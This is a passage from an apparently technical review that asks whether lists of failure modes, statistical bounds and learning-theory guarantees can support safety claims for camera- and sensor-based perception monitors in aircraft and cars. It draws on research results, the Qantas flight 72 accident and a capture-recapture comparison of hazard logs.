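| It may pass if all the outputs it compares are wrong | Up to 3 |
| It may pass if any output it compares is wrong | 0 |

Antonante and colleagues describe the last kind of test as the easiest to build, and they assumed tests of this kind when they ran their non-probabilistic method. The guarantee does not hold under that assumption.

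They also derive a limit on the average number of mistakes per sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

future average ≤ test average + N √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of failure modes and n is the number of independent test samples. An accuracy of 93.30% over 16 failure modes means about 1.1 mistakes per sample. With 165 samples, the size of the test set, and 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.7, for a limit of 2.8. Reducing that term to 0.17 would take 16,500 samples. The formula also requires future samples to come from the same distribution, and it counts a missed pedestrian and a mislabelled car as one mistake each. The experiment's samples were probably far from independent, since the tests ran every 0.3 seconds in the same few scenarios.

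The best evidence for this view comes from an extra scenario, not included in the monitor's training, in which a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor could detect the disagreement between their outputs without anyone having listed deer as a hazard. It raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds and there were no false alarms.

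But the alarm stopped partway through. The deer moved out of the radar's view and into the lidar's, and for a few metres the camera and the lidar both missed it. Both showed a clear road, so their outputs matched and every test passed. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that keeps track of obstacles detected earlier, because a deer that leaves the radar's view is probably still there.

### Contracts on how wrong an estimate may be

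The runway list also needs a tolerance for "wrong position", and a perception contract supplies one. For each true state of the aircraft, the contract gives a set of estimates that the camera system may return. It has to satisfy two conditions:

1. The real camera system's estimates stay inside the set throughout a stated range of environments.
2. The aircraft stays safe as long as the estimates do.

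*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a simulated automatic landing. A network finds key points on the runway, and other software uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The permitted error varies along the approach.

The team varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. Its algorithm uses sampled images to estimate how large the errors get, then calculates everywhere the aircraft could go with errors of that size. If the aircraft might leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors, and repeats the calculation. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a range of conditions in which the calculated paths stayed inside the boxes.

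Some of the removed conditions would have been hard to guess. When the sun was about 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, the system worked badly in nearly normal ambient light because glare washed out the runway. In dimmer surroundings, sun at the same angle helped by making up for the lack of light. A hazard list with separate entries for "low sun" and "dim light" could easily miss this interaction.

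In 30 simulated landings within the accepted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes. In 10 landings outside those conditions, it left the boxes 8 times. At 95% confidence, the 30 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The mathematical proof is stronger, but it assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract. Estimates satisfied it in 92.4% of the 40,000 samples that the team used to build the contract, and 98.6% of the time along the 30 simulated landings. In one of those landings, the aircraft left the region that the algorithm had calculated, although it stayed safe.

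Li, Yang and colleagues warn that their guarantees make sense only if operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples. A wet runway or a new style of marking could break the contract without changing the brightness or the sun angle. The aircraft also cannot check the contract directly in flight, because the permitted estimates depend on its true position. The contract sets how much error is safe, but the engineer still needs a monitor to detect larger errors.

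### Learning readable rules for missed objects

Another approach is to learn which conditions tend to precede a wrong output. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor from fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. They ran an object detector on a public set of driving images and recorded when it missed something. The monitor grouped the images by weather, type of road, time of day and image qualities such as brightness and contrast.

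It found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One centred on very dark images of city streets on clear nights, and the other on certain city images under overcast daytime skies. An engineer can read and question these rules and use them to exclude conditions from the operating domain, which is much harder to do with a neural network's internal score.

Salvi and colleagues removed the two groups from the operating domain and assumed that a separate monitor would detect when the car left that domain. They tested the fuzzy monitor on the remaining images, about 2,300, and compared it with a program that raised alarms at random. A hazardous miss here means failing to detect a stopped car ahead.

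| Error and monitor | Errors caught, as a share of images | Errors missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any miss, random alarms | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Any miss, fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| Hazardous miss, random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Hazardous miss, fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered, but it caught only about 4% of all misses and none of the roughly 11 hazardous ones. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor can improve safety while keeping the system available. They attribute the small gain to the restricted operating domain, which leaves little for a monitor to improve. This explanation is plausible for the hazardous misses, which were rare, but less convincing for misses in general, which still occurred in about 40% of the images.

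The method also reintroduces a list of causes, because its rules can mention only the conditions that someone chose to record. An unrecorded condition can affect the detector without appearing in any rule. The readable rules may be more useful for deciding where to use the detector than for catching its errors on the road.

### When several modules make the same mistake

The main objection to this view is that one unforeseen condition can cause the same error in several modules. Comparisons between modules depend on their errors being different, which is an assumption about causes. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a shared cause, this happens about eleven times as often. An engineer who has not identified the shared cause has no obvious way to estimate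 that fraction except by observing how often the detectors fail together.

Defenders reply that designers can choose sensors that work on different physical principles. Two networks trained on similar photographs may well share a weakness, but a radar does not depend on the deer's colour or on daylight. This reply is persuasive, but such sensors can still share hazards. For example, spray on wet motorways affects both cameras and lidar.

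Defenders can add that when two modules both fail, comparing them misses the error only if their wrong outputs match. Two modules that misplace a runway for unrelated reasons will probably put it in different places. This argument is good for position errors but weak for missed objects, because two detectors that miss the same deer both output a clear road, whatever the reasons.

A missed runway is easier to handle than a missed deer, because the crew knows a runway should be there. If the camera system reports no runway, the aircraft can abandon the approach. A wrong but plausible position is more dangerous than a missed runway, and satellite navigation would be a good independent check on it. But Bruvik and colleagues see camera-based landing as especially promising where satellite signals are degraded or unavailable, and there the aircraft would have to do without that check.

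## The view that what the list omits can be bounded by statistics or tests

Supporters of this view accept that a hazard list will always omit some conditions that nobody foresaw, including some that can mislead two sensors at once. They argue that a safety claim only needs a limit on how often the omitted conditions cause harm, and that engineers can estimate this limit without knowing what those conditions are. Similarly, an insurer can predict the number of claims next year without foreseeing the cause of each one.

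By the coverage formula, omissions add at most 1 − p to the share of failures that a monitor misses, where p is the assumption coverage. An engineer who can show that 1 − p is at most 1% can therefore leave the list incomplete and add one percentage point to the estimated share of missed failures. Developers who follow ISO 21448 evaluate the remaining risk before release (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023), so the standard leaves room for this kind of argument.

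### Hours without a new kind of event

Suppose that new kinds of dangerous event arrive at random, at a combined rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is exp(−λn). If none occurs, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting exp(−λn) to 0.05 gives the upper limit:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n

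The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Limit to demonstrate, per hour | Hours needed without an event | Time for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Flight hours alone cannot demonstrate the limit in the last row, which large airliners have to meet for catastrophic failures. If a single new kind of failure turns up, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs 47 million hours instead of 30 million to show a rate of 10⁻⁷.

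Researchers have applied the same rule to self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) discusses a calculation by RAND, an American research institute, that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) aims for half the human rate, uses a slightly higher estimate of that rate and adds a safety factor of 2, which raises the distance to 844 million miles. Because these calculations count every fatal accident, whatever its cause, a limit on the total is also a limit on accidents with unlisted causes, and nobody has to decide which accidents were on the list.

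A perception monitor has to meet a stricter limit than the whole car, because perception is only one source of risk. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) sets the monitor's limit between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human accident rate, which multiplies the test distance by 20 to 1,000. It also considers replacing the 3 in the rule of three with 9.21, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence.

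An assessor who already has good evidence needs less test driving. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial belief about the failure rate and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that belief. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, an assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify separately.

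However, this kind of confidence can be fragile. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four versions of the calculation for a classifier. All four require the same number of classifications when no failure occurs. After one failure, one version never again reaches 95% confidence, no matter how many correct classifications follow.

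A backup can also reduce how reliable the engineer has to show the camera to be. If an independent backup fails to act once in 10,000 times, a camera that makes dangerous errors at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The engineer then needs 300,000 hours of evidence for the camera instead of 3 billion. But the argument now depends mostly on the camera and the backup failing independently, an assumption that ice on two vanes violates.

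The rule also requires someone to notice the events. An operator could compare the runway camera's positions with satellite navigation after each flight. Without a check like this, hours with no reported errors are weak evidence that no errors occurred.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

The 3/n rule is less useful when new kinds of failure keep turning up, as they probably would for a camera. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on a similar problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is

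chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events

If 1,000 recorded errors include 60 kinds that have each occurred once, the estimated probability that the next error will be of a new kind is 6%. An error picked at random from the 1,000 has a 6% chance of being the only one of its kind, and it is a reasonable stand-in for the next error.

The estimate supplies the missing number in the coverage formula. Suppose the runway team's monitor catches 99.9% of errors of listed kinds and no others. It then misses 0.94 × 0.1% + 6%, or about 6.1%, of all errors, and nearly all of those are of unlisted kinds. If the network makes an error on one approach in 1,000, errors of unlisted kinds occur on about 6 approaches in 100,000.

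Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to conditions with too few examples, since a model may also do badly on conditions it has had only one or two examples of. When they divided data from wearable motion sensors finely by activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, about 95% of the probability fell on states with fewer than five examples. Diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions gave a similar figure.

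These results depend heavily on how one divides the states. One of the motion datasets had 14 states when Pal and colleagues counted only activities, 44 when they added tilt, and 78 when they added intensity. The runway team could likewise get almost any estimate by changing its categories. If it sorts 1,000 errors into ten broad categories such as "glare", probably none will contain only one error, and the estimate will be zero. If it sorts them by airport, sun angle, wetness and paint wear, nearly every error will be alone in its category, and the estimate will approach 100%. As with the hazard list, the team would have to fix its categories in advance. One sensible rule is to put two errors in the same category only if the same check should catch both.

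Even with good categories, the estimate is too rough for very small probabilities. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error can be as large as about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 events. An error of that size is acceptable for an estimate of 6% but not for a claim of 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 as the data grow, unless the distribution meets certain conditions.

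For instance, if every known kind of error has occurred dozens of times, the estimate is zero. But another kind that makes up one error in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 1,000 errors. The 3/n rule is safer here. If the team fixed its list beforehand and none of the next 1,000 errors fell outside it, the team can be 95% confident that unlisted kinds make up at most about 0.3% of errors.

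Developers can also use the number of kinds seen once as a warning that the search will be long. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), there may be so many rare triggering events that finding enough of them before release is impractical. Developers would then keep finding new kinds, and the Good-Turing estimate would fall slowly. A related method, capture-recapture, estimates omissions from the overlap between independent searches.

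### Calibrating a monitor on faults

The 3/n rule and the Good-Turing estimate bound how often unlisted failures occur, but an engineer also wants to know how many of them the monitor will catch. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold by ranking past scores, can bound the miss rate directly. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) used it in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from camera images. They counted an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees as a perception fault.

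When the monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft brakes to a stop. To do this, it needs to know only its speed, which other sensors measure. The controller also plans every movement so that a safe stop remains possible, because a fallback that starts too late can itself be dangerous.

The monitor uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its anomaly score. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold in three steps:

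1. They ran the aircraft in the conditions it would meet in service, with a supervisor program that knew the true position and stopped the aircraft at the first perception fault.
2. For each run with a fault, they recorded the anomaly score at that moment.
3. They set the monitor to raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeded a low-ranking score on that list.

Suppose 99 calibration runs each had a fault, and the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores at the first fault. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its score at the first fault is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, so the monitor misses at most about 5% of first faults. The method takes only one score from each run because the runs are independent, while images within a run resemble one another.

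Setting the threshold from normal images fixes the false alarm rate but leaves the miss rate unknown. Calibrating it on faults instead fixes the miss rate, with no control over false alarms. That guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is useless, but the aircraft would then stop on almost every run.

The general limit is

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

where δ is the chosen risk, N is the number of calibration runs with a fault, and D measures how much the situations at the first fault differ between calibration and service. D runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With a δ of 5%, 99 faults and a D of zero, the limit is 6%, slightly looser than the ranking argument gives.

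The team had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. It then calibrated the monitor on 100 runs in varied weather and at different times of day, and tested it on 900 more. The miss rate stayed below every limit the team tried. Even with the limit at 5%, the monitor raised almost no false alarms. With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have failed.

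The 900 test runs drew their weather conditions from the same mixture as the 100 calibration runs, although nobody gave the monitor a list of those conditions and the network had never trained on rain or snow. Sinha and colleagues prove that D is zero if the distribution of environments stays fixed and the calibration runs use their controller with the supervisor. Otherwise, they need further assumptions to put a tight limit on D. If 10% of faults in service came from a condition that never caused a fault during calibration, D would be at least 10%, and the limit in the example would rise from 6% to at least 16%.

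Stricter miss-rate targets also require more calibration faults. A useful monitor needs more than 19 for a target of 5%, and more than 9,999 for 0.01%. A simulator can produce that many, but then D includes any difference between the simulator and real flight.

### Guarantees that hold for any shift

Some methods from learning theory do not require a stable mixture of conditions. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows new data to differ from the training data in any way, even if an adversary chooses them. The learner uses labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new examples to produce a classifier that may reject examples instead of labelling them. The guarantee limits the share of new examples that the classifier accepts and mislabels, plus the share of examples from the training distribution that it rejects.

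The classifier must be able to reject examples because some new images may be unlike anything in the training data. It also needs the unlabelled batch, because otherwise an adversary could find one image that the classifier gets wrong and repeat it thousands of times. Each copy might look normal, and only the cluster would be suspicious. An airport with unusual markings could cause the same problem without an adversary, since every approach there would produce similar images.

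Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival of the same type that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new ones.
3. Reject every example on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share ε of the new batch, not counting examples already rejected.

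The proof assumes that this type of classifier can express the correct rule. That rule then agrees with the classifier on all the training examples, so it is always a possible rival. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the search would have continued. Rejectron also never rejects training examples, so it seldom rejects new examples like them. The method does not require anyone to name conditions such as fog or glare.

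The number of examples needed depends on d, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. For n labelled and n unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate on ordinary data is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

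With a d of 10 and a million examples of each kind, the limits are about 7% for errors and 3.4% for rejections, at 95% confidence. For a large neural network, d can be in the millions, and the formula then gives a limit above 100%. A better proof could not help much, because in the worst case the total of errors and rejections provably shrinks no faster than √(d/n).

They tried a simple version on handwritten letters, training on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half the new images were capitals in one test and near-copies of images that the classifier had got wrong in the other. An older method that ignores the unlabelled batch had an error rate of 0.8% on the first test and 77% on the second. The new method's simple version learned to tell training images from new ones, and rejected images that clearly belonged to the new set. With a suitable threshold, it kept errors and unnecessary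 rejections low on both tests.

Rejectron's search for rivals can take impractically long, even for simple types of classifier. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the algorithm accept or reject the batch as a whole. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

- If it accepts the batch, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the new data.
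- If the new inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of the inputs and of products of several inputs. For two inputs x and y, the moments up to degree 2 are the averages of x, y, x², y² and xy. The algorithm rejects the batch if any moment up to degree k differs too much from its value in training.

Matching moments are enough for certain types of rule. Suppose two polynomials of degree k enclose the correct rule, one always above it and the other always below, and the gap between them is small on average in the training data. The average squared gap depends only on the data's moments. If enough moments match between the training data and the new data, the gap is also small in the new data, and a classifier that did well in training can't do much worse on the new data. This holds regardless of what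 caused the shift.

### What the guarantees cost

The algorithms need a batch of new data before they can produce a result. If the runway camera records ten images a second for three minutes on each approach, collecting a million images takes about 560 approaches in the new conditions. The first aircraft to meet those conditions has no batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that late results can still be valuable, for instance when a daily check finds a cluster of unusual scans. An airline could check each day's images and warn the next day's crews.

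Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the method to a system that acts over time. The system learns from recordings of an expert's observations and actions, and stops as soon as any of a small set of rival policies disagrees with its own. It also needs recordings of an expert's observations in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. For a new airport, camera recordings from ordinary approaches by human pilots might be enough.

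The rules that these algorithms can learn efficiently are simpler than an image network. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan mainly consider single flat boundaries, combinations of such boundaries, and decision trees. Later work has extended the range:

- *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient complete algorithms for rejecting individual examples.
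- Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms for neural networks. Running time is manageable for some networks with one hidden layer, but it can grow very quickly with depth.
- Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the rejection of individual examples much faster. For boundaries defined by quadratic equations, the running time used to grow exponentially with the number of inputs and now grows only polynomially.

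Runway detectors are still far outside this range. A one-megapixel colour image has three million inputs and about 4.5 trillion second-degree moments. Developers could apply the theory to a few dozen of the network's features instead, where a flat boundary might be enough. They would then have to assume that one simple rule on those features is right in both old and new conditions, which might not hold under glare.

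Most of the efficient algorithms also assume that the training data have a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that efficient algorithms need some such assumption even for a single flat boundary, unless the learner can ask for the labels of examples it chooses. This result depends on a widely held belief about which problems are hard to compute. They also prove that, without assumptions about the training data, rejecting whole batches is as hard as rejecting single examples.

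The guarantees are strongest when the correct label for an image never changes. That assumption is mostly reasonable for a runway, but two identical images of parallel runways can have different correct answers if air traffic control has assigned a different runway each time. Even with fixed labels, the network may be unable to express the correct rule. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that no algorithm can avoid an error roughly proportional to λ, the lowest sum of training error and error on new data that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve.

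Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, lowers the limit by removing a separate term for training error. If the best classifier is wrong on 2% of the old data and 2% of the new, the limit falls from about 6% to about 4%. But Stavropoulos notes that developers generally cannot estimate λ without labels for the new data. The limit for an accepted batch therefore contains an unknown number unless someone labels a sample.

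### The objection that the future may differ

The main objection to the statistical bounds is that they may not hold after the distribution shifts. The 3/n rule and the Good-Turing estimate treat future events as further draws from the same distribution, and conformal calibration needs a D close to zero. Thirty million hours without a new kind of error at American airports may be weak evidence about the first month in Europe. The system can also change, and *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to a self-driving car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles.

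One reply is to keep the operating domain narrow. An operator could approve the camera only for 20 named airports in clear daylight, where scenes vary less from one year to the next. But a narrow domain produces evidence more slowly, because fewer flights qualify, and it still includes some difficult conditions, such as a low sun on a wet runway.

Operators can also keep monitoring the network in service. Pal and colleagues recommend this alongside their own measure, which describes coverage before release and cannot show whether conditions have since changed. However, a change in the rate of rare errors takes a long time to detect. Suppose a fleet flies 3 million hours a year, and a new type of runway light raises the rate of dangerous errors from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. The operator would wait four months on average for the first such error and would have a 5% chance of seeing none in a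 year. The operator would detect the change much sooner by tracking minor errors. If the fleet makes 1,000 approaches a day and the network normally makes a minor error on one of them, a tenfold increase would be obvious within days.

Recalibration is the most practical response to a known change in conditions. Sinha and colleagues give the example of taking an aircraft trained on images of American runways to Europe and running some trials there first. Their experiment needed only 100 runs to calibrate the monitor, without retraining the network. An airline could do the same before serving a new airport or installing a retrained network. If nobody notices the change, the old threshold stays in use and its guarantee no longer applies.

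## How complete the lists behind conventional monitors have been

The views differ partly on whether engineers ever had complete failure-mode lists for conventional sensors. If they did, a learned detector lacks something that ordinary monitors have. If the lists always had gaps, the two differ only in degree, and the size of the gaps matters most. The evidence is patchy, and the most detailed evidence comes from one accident.

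### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it twice pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its explanation in *In-flight upset* (2011).

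The A330 has three angle-of-attack vanes. Three air data inertial reference units, which are computers that process sensor readings, pass the angles to the flight control computers. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, so a simple vote could discard the only correct reading. The flight computers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, with two protections:

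- If any reading differed from the middle one by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If vane 1 or vane 2 differed from the middle reading by more than a threshold, even for a moment, the computers used the last good value for the next 1.2 seconds.

After 1.2 seconds, the computers calculated a new value by averaging the current readings from vanes 1 and 2. For that one sample, they did not check whether either reading was far from the median. The table shows how this logic handled different errors.

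| Error | Response of the flight computers |
| --- | --- |
| Vane 1 jumps to a wrong value and stays there | They hold the last good value, reject unit 1 after a second, then use vanes 2 and 3 |
| Vane 1 drifts steadily away | The same, after a brief and minor effect |
| Vane 1 has one short spike | They hold the last good value, then return to normal |
| Vane 1 has a short spike, and another is present 1.2 seconds after the first began | They accept the second spike as a true reading |
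| Two vanes are wrong by a similar amount | They reject the correct vane |

On flight 72, unit 1 began to send spikes in all its data. The unit's processor was probably attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another. Airbus used simulations to reconstruct the first pitch-down:

1. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees. A spike from unit 1 made the computers hold that value.
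2. The spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, unit 1 was sending another spike, of 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the 2.3 degrees from vane 2 and got about 26 degrees.
4. Two protections against high angles of attack responded by moving the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

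Airbus introduced the 1.2-second hold to fix an earlier problem. During a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand vanes of an A340 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the left-hand vane, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the logic, then assessed and tested the new version, but its engineers did not notice that the redesign had created another failure scenario.

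### What the safety analyses had listed

Airbus came close to predicting the accident in its safety assessment. It listed the use of too high an angle of attack as a failure condition, with a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract as one possible result. It classified this as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. It also identified one way this could happen, with two units sending wrong data at the same time. Airbus calculated that the probability of this was below its own target of one in a billion per flight hour, which was stricter than the regulations required.

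Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered failures of a single unit, including spikes, and had concluded that the design could handle them all. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight.

The list therefore included the wrong output and its consequence, but the analysts missed one way the output could arise, so they underestimated its probability. The runway camera's list of wrong outputs is complete, but analysts could still miss a cause of one of those outputs and underestimate its probability.

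Airbus relied partly on a 1992 FMEA by the unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, which analysed the unit's circuits one by one. The manufacturer then estimated the rates of ten failure conditions for each of 53 output quantities, including frozen outputs, drifts, delays, oscillations and gain errors. Gain errors are the scaling faults that the usual list of four omits. None of the component analyses predicted frequent spikes. After the accident, the manufacturer searched its FMEA for failure modes that might help explain the spikes and found none.

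Yet one of the ten conditions was "indeterminate output", meaning the output could have any value. The ATSB notes that data spikes fit both this description and "large error". The manufacturer had estimated that the angle of attack would be indeterminate, without the unit detecting it, 0.11 times per million flight hours. But the entry covered many unrelated failures, and it did not lead anyone to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. If an entry counts only when its tests resemble the failure, as suggested for the runway team, this failure mode was unlisted.

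The unit also had built-in tests, which the manufacturer estimated would detect 98.5% of failures in the processor module. That estimate came from the same safety analysis, so it could not account for a mode that the analysis had missed. Several tests might have caught the spikes, but none did:

- The range check ran before the processor mixed up the data, and most of the spikes were within the permitted range anyway.
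- A test that sent a known pattern through the output circuits and read it back checked the transmitters and receivers. It did not check how the processor handled flight data.
- A comparison of the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch used inertial data, which the unit had already marked as invalid. Even a failed comparison would have produced only a maintenance message.
- A comparison with the other two units ran only during takeoff.

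ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the flaw without knowing that a unit could fail in this way. They would have had to examine how the flight computers' logic responded to all types of input in each mode of operation, especially when it switched modes. This is feasible for a small algorithm with three main inputs, although ATSB acknowledges that it would not be simple for a whole complex system. Such an analysis can find flaws even when the list of sensor failures is incomplete, but it would be far harder to apply to a neural network that takes in millions of pixel values.

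### How rare the omission was

The units had accumulated over 128 million hours of operation by April 2010, with three known cases of the data-spike failure. That is a rate of

3 / 128,000,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

or about one case every 43 million hours. Only one of the three, on flight 72, made an aircraft pitch down. A330s and A340s had flown about 28 million hours by then, so the rate of such pitch-downs was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

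These figures suggest that the list was incomplete, even for equipment that an airliner's flight controls depended on and that specialists had analysed part by part. They can also be read as showing that the omitted failure was rare enough to be tolerable. Certification guidance nominally allowed a hazardous event a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the ATSB concludes that the pitch-down rate was within that range.

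The second reading needs some qualification. One event is weak evidence for a rate, and the 95% upper limit, 4.7/n for n = 28 million flight hours, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is slightly too high. The record fits Airbus's own target of 10⁻⁹ less well, because at that rate the chance of seeing even one such pitch-down in those hours would have been less than 3%.

The average rate also hides large differences between units. More than 8,000 units were in service, but two of the three cases involved the same one, and the third involved a unit with a similar configuration and serial number. The ATSB suspects that a small number of units had a marginal hardware weakness. If the unit that failed twice had run for the average of roughly 16,000 hours, it failed about once every 8,000 hours.

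The count also depends on people recognising the failure. When the same unit sent spikes in September 2006, the crew saw a stream of false warnings and eventually switched the unit off. Maintenance staff realigned and tested it, found no further problem, and left it in service.

The omission had little effect on the coverage figure, because a rare failure mode hardly changes detection coverage even if it injures more than 100 people. The manufacturer had predicted 6.34 detected and 0.10 undetected failures of the processor module per million hours. Adding the data spikes at their observed average rate raises the undetected rate to about 0.12 per million hours, which lowers the module's detection coverage by less than half a percentage point.

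General protections limited the harm from the gap in the list. During the 2006 flight, the spikes continued for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. On flight 72, the flight computers filtered out almost all of the spikes. Nobody had designed these protections for this failure mode, but they blocked most of the spikes because they reacted to any large disagreement between vanes.

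The failure-mode lists for conventional monitors and learned detectors therefore differ in completeness only by degree. Vane engineers have a long service record, which eventually showed that this omission was rare. But regulators did not have that record when they approved the aircraft, and had to rely on an analysis that had missed the scenario.

Airbus then extended the list. According to ATSB, the company reviewed which sizes, durations and frequencies of spikes could affect control of the aircraft, considered other patterns of incorrect data, and added the lessons to its guidance for system designers. ATSB also describes an interim software change that modified the monitoring and filtering of five quantities, including angle of attack. All of Qantas's A330s had the change by November 2009. When another unit began sending spikes in December 2008, the crew already had a new procedure and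 switched off that unit's air data after 28 seconds.

The investigators never found out what triggered the failure. They considered most explanations unlikely, but had too little evidence to judge whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Engineers could still protect aircraft against the failure mode because they knew what the wrong output looked like.

### Two contractors and two hazard logs

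An accident can reveal one omission from a list, but not how many others remain. Comparing two lists made by separate teams gives a rough estimate of that number. Caseley, Guerra and Froome made this comparison in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, for a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and each kept a hazard log, a register of the ways the system could cause harm.

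The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, releases them and later catches some more. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

For hazards, let N be the unknown total, N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the two teams found, and N₁₂ the number that both found. If the second team is just as likely to find a hazard that the first team found as one that it missed, it should find the same share of the first team's list as of all hazards:

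N₁₂ / N₁ ≈ N₂ / N

Rearranging gives the estimate

N ≈ N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Independent safety auditors matched the entries in the two logs halfway through the assessment and again at the end. The second auditor did not see the first one's results.

| | Midpoint | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards in contractor 1's log | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards in contractor 2's log | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards in both logs | 22 | 35 |
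| Different hazards found in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of estimated total found by contractor 1 | 66.7% | 85.4% |
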